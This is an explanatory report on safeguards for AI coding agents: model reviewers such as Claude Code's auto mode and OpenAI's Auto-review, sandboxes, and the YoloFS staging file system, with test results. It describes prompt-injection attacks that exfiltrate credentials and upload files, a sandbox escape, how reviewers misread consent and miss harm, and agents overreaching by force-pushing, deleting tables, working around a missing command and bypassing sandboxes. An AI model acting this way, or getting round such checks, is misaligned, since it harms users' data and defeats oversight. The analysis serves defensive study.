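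Going back to asking the user for approval is a weak last resort when the user has no security training. An agent that is blocked three times in a row may be doing something harmless that the rules don't cover, or it may be trying to do something it shouldn't, and the user has to work out which. In Yan's experiment, people outside the software industry approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a model had referred to them.

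### The results from March 2026

Anthropic measured auto mode's false positive rate, the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks, on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured the false negative rate on 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 attempted data thefts that it generated for the test.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Filter and second check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
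| Overreach missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check makes auto mode much less annoying. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the filter alone would block 850, while the two steps together block 40. But the two steps together also let through more than twice as much overreach as the filter alone. Anthropic could have shipped a stricter reviewer but decided the extra interruptions weren't worth it. This is reasonable for a product that competes with bypass mode.

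The 17 per cent figure is rough because it is based on only 52 actions, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. An employee had refused each of these actions or somebody had flagged it later, so the set contains no overreach that went unnoticed.

### Mistaking a related request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. In one example, a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent force-pushed, which overwrites the history stored on the shared server. The request was about the same code changes, but the user hadn't asked for a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that did more good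 than harm.

It is hard for any reviewer to tell which actions a user has permitted, because people rarely spell out what they are asking for. Someone who asks an agent to tidy their desktop expects it to move files without asking about each one. Requiring explicit permission for every action would bring back the constant prompts, but a reviewer that infers permission will sometimes allow actions the user didn't want.

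According to the current documentation, a user who wants to clear a block has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough without the name of the branch. One approval normally covers one action. These rules should reduce the mistakes about consent, but the August results don't include a new figure for the 52 actions. The rules are also hard to follow for someone who has never heard of a force-push.

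The user's own words still strongly affect what the reviewer approves. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, got Claude Code to propose particular tool calls by placing instructions in the system prompt, the background text that a model receives before the user's first message. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call they presented, because it is designed to let the user's messages establish what the agent may do. But users also paste in text they didn't write, such as setup instructions from a website, and this may give a stranger's words the same authority as their own. For the worst cases, Anthropic has added "hard denies", which cover actions the reviewer should never approve even at the user's request, such as sending secrets to an outside address.

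A user can also forbid an action in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the reviewer should block a push that its rules would otherwise allow. But the reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation each time it checks an action, so they are lost if compaction deletes them. Summer Yue thought this had happened to her instruction to OpenClaw. Anthropic recommends that anyone who needs a guarantee use a deny rule, which the harness stores separately from the conversation.

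### The evidence from August 2026

Anthropic published a post in August with more evidence for making auto mode the default. Besides the study in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 testers did, it reports an analysis of real sessions and two tests with outside companies.

Anthropic analysed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. Auto mode also had a lower rate of unrequested harm at every other level of severity.

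These are real sessions, but nobody assigned users to a mode at random. People who choose manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and the post doesn't say how many there were in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, for example, 6 sessions with serious harm in each mode would give rates of 6.3 and 2.4 per cent. Those counts are invented, but the published figures don't rule out something similar.

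Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the reviewer. Apollo retested it partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught.

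The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent across all the attacks, but these included the ones Anthropic had used to improve the reviewer. The result on the unseen attacks is therefore better evidence that the reviewer had improved in general. Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither percentage is an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

### The Trajectory Labs test

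Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as stolen data or a fraudulent payment. The test covered three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which has its own model reviewer, called Auto-review.

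| Harness and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

No attacks succeeded in auto mode, but the reviewer accounts for little of that result. The models themselves resisted almost every attack even in bypass mode, where about two in 2,160 succeeded, if the average covers the same three models. The effect of a reviewer is much easier to see in Codex, where successful attacks fell from about 137 in 720 to 42.

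A rate of zero also doesn't mean that attacks can't succeed. Seventy-two scenarios run ten times each are less informative than 720 different ones. If 4 per cent of attacks like these succeeded against auto mode, about one in twenty tests of 72 scenarios would still have no successful attacks.

The comparison between the companies also needs caution. The testers gave both harnesses the same simple browser connection, without the protections that each company builds into its browser extension. They had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so none of the tested models had faced them before. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change those results.

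Willison, who has warned about prompt injection for years, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wanted more independent confirmation. He described an attack he thought no version of auto mode could stop. A package includes ordinary-looking instructions telling the agent to download some files with a helper program before running the tests. The agent runs the command, which also looks ordinary, and the helper program steals the user's data.

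### From an option to the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It also stopped charging those customers for the extra text the reviewer processes. Companies on the Enterprise plan, and people who use Claude through cloud providers, still had to turn it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Later versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan.

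On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This matters more for people without technical training, who are more likely to use the apps than a terminal. However, Anthropic notes that the data in its August post applies only to Claude Code, and the figures may not hold for an agent that sends email or edits a shared calendar, whose harmful actions can look like ordinary office work.

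### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. It reviews a narrower range of actions than Anthropic's reviewer because Codex already runs most actions inside a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as running a command outside the sandbox.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the user would have seen 720 prompts.

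In tests with synthetic cases, Auto-review blocked 90.3 per cent of overreach and 99.3 per cent of prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The share of prompt injections blocked fell to 90.2 per cent when the researchers included attacks that deleted or altered files. They say that the reviewer mostly allowed these because the damage wasn't serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. A home user might consider the same damage to their own files serious.

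The two companies made opposite choices about what the reviewer should read. OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the tool results that Anthropic removes, and it can occasionally look things up for itself. This should make it better at telling whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it, but hostile text can also reach it more directly. OpenAI's testers misled it into approving commands. No published test compares the two choices with everything else held equal. The Trajectory Labs test can't show which works better because the agents used different models.

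Auto-review also stops the agent sooner, ending its current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can override a refusal to let the agent retry that exact action once, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again.

OpenAI hasn't changed its default in the same way. Its *Running Codex safely* describes Auto-review as a feature that users turn on. Trębacz and colleagues wrote in April that OpenAI's staff already used Auto-review for most of their work in the Codex desktop app.

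### Independent tests

Independent researchers have reported much worse results for auto mode. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it within weeks of its release on AmPermBench, their set of 128 requests about maintaining software systems. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves something open, such as which items the agent should change or how much risk is acceptable. The researchers judged 253 actions against a list of what the user had authorised.

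Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8 per cent of all actions were edits inside the project, which never reach the reviewer. For example, when agents couldn't find the usual command for a clean-up job, they often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead, which had much the same effect. In clean-up jobs, auto mode missed 92.9 per cent of the actions that went too far.

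The reviewer performed poorly even on the 160 actions that reached it. It blocked 29.7 per cent of those that went too far and 31.9 per cent of the acceptable ones, so a block on these requests did not indicate that an action was dangerous.

Ji and colleagues don't claim that their result contradicts Anthropic's 17 per cent. They chose ambiguous requests on purpose, while Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since April. But people who don't know the technical terms probably write more ambiguous requests than Anthropic's engineers do, so the figure for them could fall between the two.

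*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) examined harm that the command doesn't show by running Claude Code in auto mode on two sets of tasks. The first set contained 682 programming requests that were likely to cause harm if the agent carried them out naively. In the second, 102 requests told the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

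The agent caused harm in 14.8 per cent of the first set and 62.7 per cent of the second. The same agent with no reviewer, in a simpler harness, caused harm in 19.7 and 71.6 per cent. In one task, the user asked the agent to update a database with the command `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables.

These figures don't measure the product Anthropic's customers use, because a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reviewed the actions instead of Anthropic's model. The agent wasn't a Claude model either. The researchers had also built a competing system, and they ran each task only once.

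Their most useful experiment doesn't depend on Anthropic's product. GPT-5.6 Luna first reviewed the second set from the text of the session alone. It blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins, and 17.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. When it also received a report of what the command had actually done in an isolated copy of the project, it blocked only 1.0 per cent of the safe twins, and harm fell to 7.8 per cent. The improvement came from the added information, not from the model becoming more careful or more capable. With only the text, it had been guessing, and a stricter reviewer would have blocked more tasks of both kinds.

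### Who checks the reviewer

The best argument for model review is that auto mode didn't get worse as a session went on, unlike the testers in Anthropic's study. The reviewer also doesn't have to finish the task. Trębacz and colleagues give the decision to a separate reviewer because the agent is under pressure to complete its work and may treat approval as an obstacle.

The reviewer isn't fully independent of the agent, however. The same company usually supplies both, and Claude Code's reviewer uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default. If the user also chose Sonnet 5 for the agent, one copy of the model is checking another. If the agent wrongly treats a command as safe, the reviewer may well do the same.

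Anthropic also profits when people use auto mode. Its post says that the mode lets agents work alone for longer and that customers who adopted it complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Longer sessions presumably use more of the service Anthropic sells. The company published some unflattering figures, including the 17 per cent, but it designed or paid for most of the favourable tests and decided which results to publish.

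Outsiders can check only some of this. Anthropic lets users print the reviewer's full list of rules but hasn't released its program, so *Ajar* had to test it from inside Claude Code. OpenAI has published Auto-review's code and rules, so anyone can read how it works, but the model that makes the decisions is still OpenAI's.

The user also sees less of what the reviewer decides. Claude Code shows a notification when it blocks an action and keeps a list of recent blocks, where the user can approve one for another try. In most sessions, the only reason the agent receives for a block is the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Actions that the reviewer wrongly allows run just as safe ones do, so nothing draws the user's attention to these harmful mistakes.

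Users may not always know that a model is reviewing actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* describes tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, the researchers set an email tool to "Needs approval", but Claude still created a draft without asking. The browser's records showed that the system had marked the action as needing no approval. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to make Claude ask every time. Creating a draft does little harm, but doing so without asking contradicted the setting.

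Codex had a clear setting for its reviewer, but it was off by default and applied to every tool in the session at once. ChatGPT asked users about every action that needed permission and gave them no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. The researchers conclude that commercial agents tend to offer either constant prompts or a model reviewer that users can barely see or control.

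### Learning what each user would allow

Another approach is to predict what a particular user would decide. Auto mode's built-in rules are the same for everyone until somebody customises them, but people differ in what they are willing to share. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which personal data it could share in situations involving health, money, entertainment and other subjects.

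The researchers then built a system that predicts these decisions by giving a language model some of the person's earlier choices as examples and by looking at what people with similar choices decided. It predicted 85.1 per cent of decisions correctly, or 94.4 per cent when limited to predictions made with high confidence. Accuracy was 66.9 per cent for new users with no history and improved considerably with a handful of earlier choices. An agent could therefore learn a person's preferences without asking hundreds of questions.

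But a system that correctly predicts a user's decisions will also repeat their mistakes. Participants often struggled to set suitable permissions, and some allowed more than they should have. If a user clicks through every prompt, the system will learn to approve everything, and it will do so faster than the user could. The method makes most sense for questions that people can answer from their own preferences, such as whether an airline may have their passport number. It is much less suitable for shell commands, because most people don't understand them well enough to have a real preference. The study also used imagined situations, and nobody's data was at risk.

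Learned permissions are one of many proposals. *How Agents Ask for Permission* reviews 21 systems that let each user have their own rules, and compares them on three aims:

- The user should have little work to do. Twelve systems try to achieve this, for instance by accepting rules in ordinary language.
- The rules should have a precise, formal meaning, so that nobody has to guess what they cover. Eleven systems aim for this.
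- Enforcement should be predictable, with the same action always getting the same answer. Twelve systems aim for this, either with ordinary program code or by asking the user.

None of the 21 systems in the survey fully achieves all three aims, which are to save the user work, give the rules a formal meaning, and enforce them predictably. Model reviewers such as auto mode save the user work but are unpredictable, since a model can answer differently when the wording changes slightly. Formal rules are more predictable, but somebody has to write them, and the people who most need protection are the least able to. The survey argues that one system could meet all three aims, since several already meet two.

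Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two others adjust their rules based on what the user allows or refuses, but don't let the user stop or reverse these changes, so one careless click could affect the agent's later decisions.

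## Sandboxes, staged changes and undo

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a test phishing email with a ready-made prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

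A model reviewer has trouble recognising such an attack because the instruction comes from the user. Blocking the agent's access to either the credentials file or the outside address would stop the theft even if no one recognised the attack.

Undo also works without a correct judgement in advance. The agent acts, and someone reverses the damage afterwards.

### What a sandbox restricts

According to Anthropic, a shell command in Claude Code's sandbox can by default write only to the working folder and a folder for temporary files. It has no direct internet connection. Its traffic goes through a program outside the sandbox, which checks each website's name against a list of permitted sites. The list starts empty, so the first visit to a new site needs approval from the user or, in auto mode, from the model reviewer.

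Some files inside the working folder are also off limits, including the settings that tell Claude Code which programs to start. Without this rule, a sandboxed command could add a program to those settings, and Claude Code would later run it with the user's full rights.

The limits on files and the network depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's SSH keys. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and get network access.

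Sandboxes come in four main forms:

- Operating-system limits. The command runs on the user's computer as usual, but the system refuses forbidden operations. Macs have a built-in mechanism for this, and Linux has tools such as bubblewrap. Windows is harder, because most of its mechanisms suit web browsers better than programming tools, as Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, explains. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Cursor therefore need WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows, although OpenAI has built a Windows sandbox for Codex.
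- Containers. The program gets its own set of files and sees only the folders that someone shares with it. It still uses the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system.
- Virtual machines. The program runs in a simulated computer with its own kernel, which separates it more strongly from the host. The makers of Cursor decided against this on Macs because virtual machines start slowly and use a lot of memory.
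- A separate computer. This can be a spare machine, a rented server or the agent company's cloud. The agent can't touch the user's own disk unless someone connects the two.

A sandbox's form matters less than what it encloses. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The tools that edit files and any MCP servers on the computer run outside it, so Anthropic considers it insufficient by itself for an agent that runs unattended. A container or virtual machine can enclose the whole harness.

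Sandboxes can also have faults. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the company Accomplish AI reported in July 2026 that Cowork could escape its virtual machine on a Mac and read and change files far outside the user's chosen folder. Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, but the next version ran Cowork in the cloud by default. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, describes this change as partial mitigation.

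Users can rarely assess a sandbox for themselves. Willison (2026), a programmer who enjoys reading sandbox documentation, complains that makers seldom document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's documentation as an exception.

### Why people switch sandboxes off

In March 2026, Anthropic described sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because each new thing the agent needs to do may require a change to the settings. Haugland notes that even basic steps in building or testing a program can need unexpected permissions. For example, installing a package usually requires internet access. Of the 290 reports Zhong and colleagues collected, 41 involved a sandbox that was too strict for the work, too loose to prevent the harm, or both.

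Users can learn little about a failed command from the harness's offer to rerun it outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues gave Codex 11 routine jobs whose commands secretly damaged files. Each time, the sandbox blocked the command, and Codex asked to run it outside so that the task could finish. The prompt showed the command but not the damage, and a user who agreed would have let a harmful program run without the sandbox's limits.

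Agreeing to these requests all day is tedious, and Zhong and colleagues report that repeated requests lead people to turn the sandbox off altogether. This is a worse form of approval fatigue because one click in the settings removes the limit from every later command.

A command can also leave the sandbox without the user noticing. According to Anthropic, when an allow rule matches a command in Claude Code's Manual mode, the rule also approves rerunning that command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Someone who once chose "don't ask again" for Python may therefore have approved this for every Python program. In bypass mode, the rerun happens without a prompt. Users can block these reruns with a setting called strict sandbox mode, but they have to know it exists.

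A sandbox that the user has turned on may not be running. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default carries on without the sandbox. Anthropic's documentation includes a test for this, in which the user asks Claude to run commands that should fail if the sandbox is working. A programmer might run the test once, but a home user will presumably assume that the sandbox works.

Harness makers have tried to make sandboxes less disruptive. Cursor's agents at first kept repeating commands that the sandbox had blocked, so Cursor changed the harness to show the agent which restriction had blocked the command and sometimes suggest requesting more permissions. This helped agents recover, but it may also lead to more requests to leave the sandbox. The code editor Zed lets its agent request specific extra permissions for a limited time and shows the user a reason. These permissions are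 much narrower than letting a command run without restrictions, but the agent presumably supplies the reason, and a hijacked agent could invent a convincing one.

Sandboxes reduce interruptions overall. Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40 per cent less often than its unsandboxed agents, according to Haugland, and Anthropic reports 84 per cent fewer permission prompts with Claude Code's sandbox. Both figures come from the companies themselves and measure interruptions, not accidents. By February 2026, about a third of Cursor requests on supported systems ran in its sandbox.

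Nearly all the complaints come from programmers, whose work is unusually hard to confine. An office worker who wants an agent to sort invoices doesn't need it to install packages or use the graphics processor. A strict sandbox may therefore suit non-specialists better than it suits the people who have tested sandboxes so far.

### What remains exposed inside

An agent in a sandbox can still damage the files it has permission to change, and it may be able to read many more. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. It has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so users have to name each file or folder themselves or turn on a broader setting that blocks reading outside the working folder. The sandbox's network limits can still keep this data from reaching a thief, but if a user approves a new website, the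 agent could send that site anything it has read.

Files can leave a sandbox even through a trusted site. Cowork can't work without Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox had to allow access to them. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox let the files through because the destination was on its list of allowed sites. Anthropic has since blocked requests that carry someone else's key. It concluded that letting an agent contact a site also lets it use everything the site can do. A user who approves a familiar name is unlikely to think of it that way.

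Online accounts are outside the sandbox. Summer Yue's emails were on a mail server, so restricting the agent's access to files on her Mac mini would not have protected them. The same is true of calendars, shared drives and online shopping accounts.

A sandbox also doesn't stop the harness from sending the text of opened files to the model.

### How YoloFS holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to deal with damage inside the boundary. It is a file system, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files. Every program the agent starts has to go through it to reach the disk, so YoloFS can detect what a command does to files.

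Suppose an agent builds a project that depends on a malicious package. With YoloFS, the build would go like this:

1. The agent runs the build command. YoloFS doesn't ask the user to approve the command, because its wording wouldn't reveal the danger.
2. A script in the package tries to read the user's SSH key. YoloFS by default asks before anything opens files in the user's home folder, so it pauses the script and shows the user which file it wants to read. The user refuses, and the script never gets the key. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses by itself.
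3. The script also changes some files. YoloFS stages these changes, which means that it stores them separately and leaves the originals alone. The agent's programs see the changed versions, so the work can continue.
4. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot, a record of the files' state at that moment. It gives the agent a list of what the command created, changed or deleted, along with the refused attempt to read the key.
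5. The agent recognises the attack from this list. It returns to the snapshot from before the command and tries a different package.
6. At the end of the session, the user looks through the remaining changes and either commits them, which applies them to the real files, or discards them. The user can also leave them for later.

The agent can't commit its own changes or answer the question of whether it may read a key. The user's answer can become a lasting rule for a file or folder, rather than for a command, so "Never read this key" applies to every program the agent runs.

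YoloFS treats reading and writing differently because it can restore a file that a script has changed, but can't take back a key that the script has read. Reading a secret therefore needs a decision beforehand, while the user can review most changes later.

### Results with hidden damage and routine tasks

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on the 11 jobs with hidden damage that they gave to Codex. In one job, a tool meant to check the code for faults deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 jobs and stopped to ask the user in the other.

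With YoloFS, no job damaged the real files. In 8 of the 11 jobs, the agent noticed the damage in the list of changes and undid it without help, though nobody had told it to look for anything destructive.

In the other three jobs, the agent accepted the damage. One script copied a project's source files to a new folder and deleted the originals, which the agent took for a normal part of the process. Two other scripts replaced settings, and the agent thought the new ones looked right. YoloFS kept all these changes staged, so a user could still have rejected them, but would have had to overrule the agent's review to do so.

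The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code. The researchers kept them small to give every agent a fair chance of spotting the problem. A deleted file is easier to notice in a small project, so an agent might do worse on a larger, real project.

The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single simple operation such as copying or deleting a file. They counted how often the agent could not continue without the user.

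| Set-up | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS roughly halved how often Claude Code interrupted the user without making it less successful, though Codex did equally well on both measures. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project folder, where YoloFS never interrupted the user and Claude Code on its own did so 0.8 times per task. For files outside the folder, YoloFS interrupted 0.9 times per task and Claude Code 1.1 times.

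A program simulated the user in these tasks and approved every request, so the results show how often YoloFS would interrupt someone, but not whether that person would answer sensibly. The count of interruptions excludes the final review, because the agent has finished by then and isn't waiting.

That review is the weakest part of the design for a non-specialist. In one of the researchers' examples, the list of changes includes a file called "authorized_keys", to which the attacker has added a key. A security specialist would be alarmed, because that file controls who can log in to the computer from elsewhere, but most people wouldn't know that. The list can also be too long to check. In a speed test based on real programming work, the session ended with more than 100,000 files to commit. This took YoloFS only 3.5 extra seconds, but a person would need weeks to read them.

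Still, YoloFS lets users judge what an agent did instead of guessing what a command might do. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that a model reviewer made far better decisions when it could see a command's actual effects, so a model could perhaps review the staged changes first and point out the few that matter. Users without security training can act on a message such as "The agent deleted 412 photographs."

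YoloFS is also a research prototype that runs only on Linux, and someone has to install it in the system's kernel. Few office workers could do that, and most of them use Windows or a Mac. YoloFS covers only files, so it doesn't stop a script from sending out project files that the script is allowed to read.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Some of an agent's mistakes can be reversed more fully than others. A user can fully restore a local file if an earlier copy survives. Emails deleted from an online account may be recoverable if the service keeps them for a while. A payment might be refundable. But nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it, or make a password secret again once a thief has seen it.

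Replacing a stolen password does stop the thief from using it again. The user has to know about the theft first, though.

The only protection against an irreversible action is to stop it beforehand. An agent can do something much like staging an email by writing a draft and leaving the user to send it. Zhong and colleagues suggest extending their approach to other systems, with undo where possible and a check before any action that can't be reversed. This brings back the permission prompt, but for far fewer actions. Whether people would read those few prompts more carefully is untested.

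Backups protect against lost files, as staging does, if the agent can't reach them. The PocketOS agent was able to reach its backups. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete or overwrite, and an agent can do the same to files on a backup drive that stays plugged in. Git also skips files that the programmer has told it to ignore, which often include large files and files containing passwords.

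A backup also has to go back far enough. If an agent fills a spreadsheet with invented figures and nobody opens it for three months, a service that keeps old versions for 30 days won't help.

### What each measure asks of a non-specialist

The measures differ most in how much the user has to do before they work.

| Measure | Who sets it up | What it costs the user | Can it be on by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
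| Operating-system sandbox | The harness maker on a Mac, partly the user on Windows | Some commands fail, and new websites may need approval | Yes, as in Cursor and Zed |
| Local virtual machine | The product's maker | Slower start and more memory | Yes, as in earlier versions of Cowork |
| Company's cloud | The product's maker | The company's servers process the files the agent opens | Yes, as in Cowork now |
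| Own container or spare computer | The user | Choosing folders, logins and network rules | No |
| Backup out of the agent's reach | The user, once | Storage space, and often a fee | Partly, where a storage service includes it |
| Staging and snapshots | The user, on Linux | A review at the end of each session | Not yet on Windows or Macs |

Sandboxes require the least work from users when the product's maker sets them up. Cursor's *Terminal* describes a sandbox that works on a Mac without any set-up, while on Windows the user must first install and configure WSL2. People without security training are the least likely to manage that extra work.

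Among products for ordinary users, Cowork has gone furthest in sandboxing its agent. Anthropic wrote that an office worker shouldn't have to judge shell commands, and so gave Cowork a boundary that is always on. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, each session now runs by default on the company's servers, in a sandbox that disappears when the session ends. On the Pro and Max plans, only tasks that began on the user's device before 6 October 2026 still run locally. The cloud agent can open local files only through the desktop app, and only in folders the user has connected.

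The move to the cloud protects the rest of the computer much better than it protects the connected folders. Anthropic's account of Cowork describes three levels of access to those folders: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. The third would probably have prevented the deletion in Davidov's case, but it presumably still lets the agent overwrite a file.

Microsoft has instead built isolation into Windows itself. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a separate user account for agents and a workspace with its own desktop. The workspace runs as a separate Windows session, which Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* calls more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations. The feature was an optional preview, off by default. Once it was on, agents could read and change the user's Desktop, Downloads, Pictures, Music and Videos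 folders (Windows Latest, 2025), where people at home keep the files they would most hate to lose.

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user finds the setting, and that default is harder to defend. Anthropic says isolation should be stronger where users are less able to supervise the agent, and it justified Claude Code's weaker isolation on the grounds that the average user is a developer who can read commands. But Anthropic also advertises Claude Code to product managers and founders, and by its own principle the sandbox should be on for them from the start.

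Undo seems to have reached consumer agents more slowly than isolation. For example, Anthropic's overview of Cowork's architecture describes no way to restore a connected folder to its state before a session. A home user who wants that protection needs an ordinary backup, set up before the agent makes a mistake.
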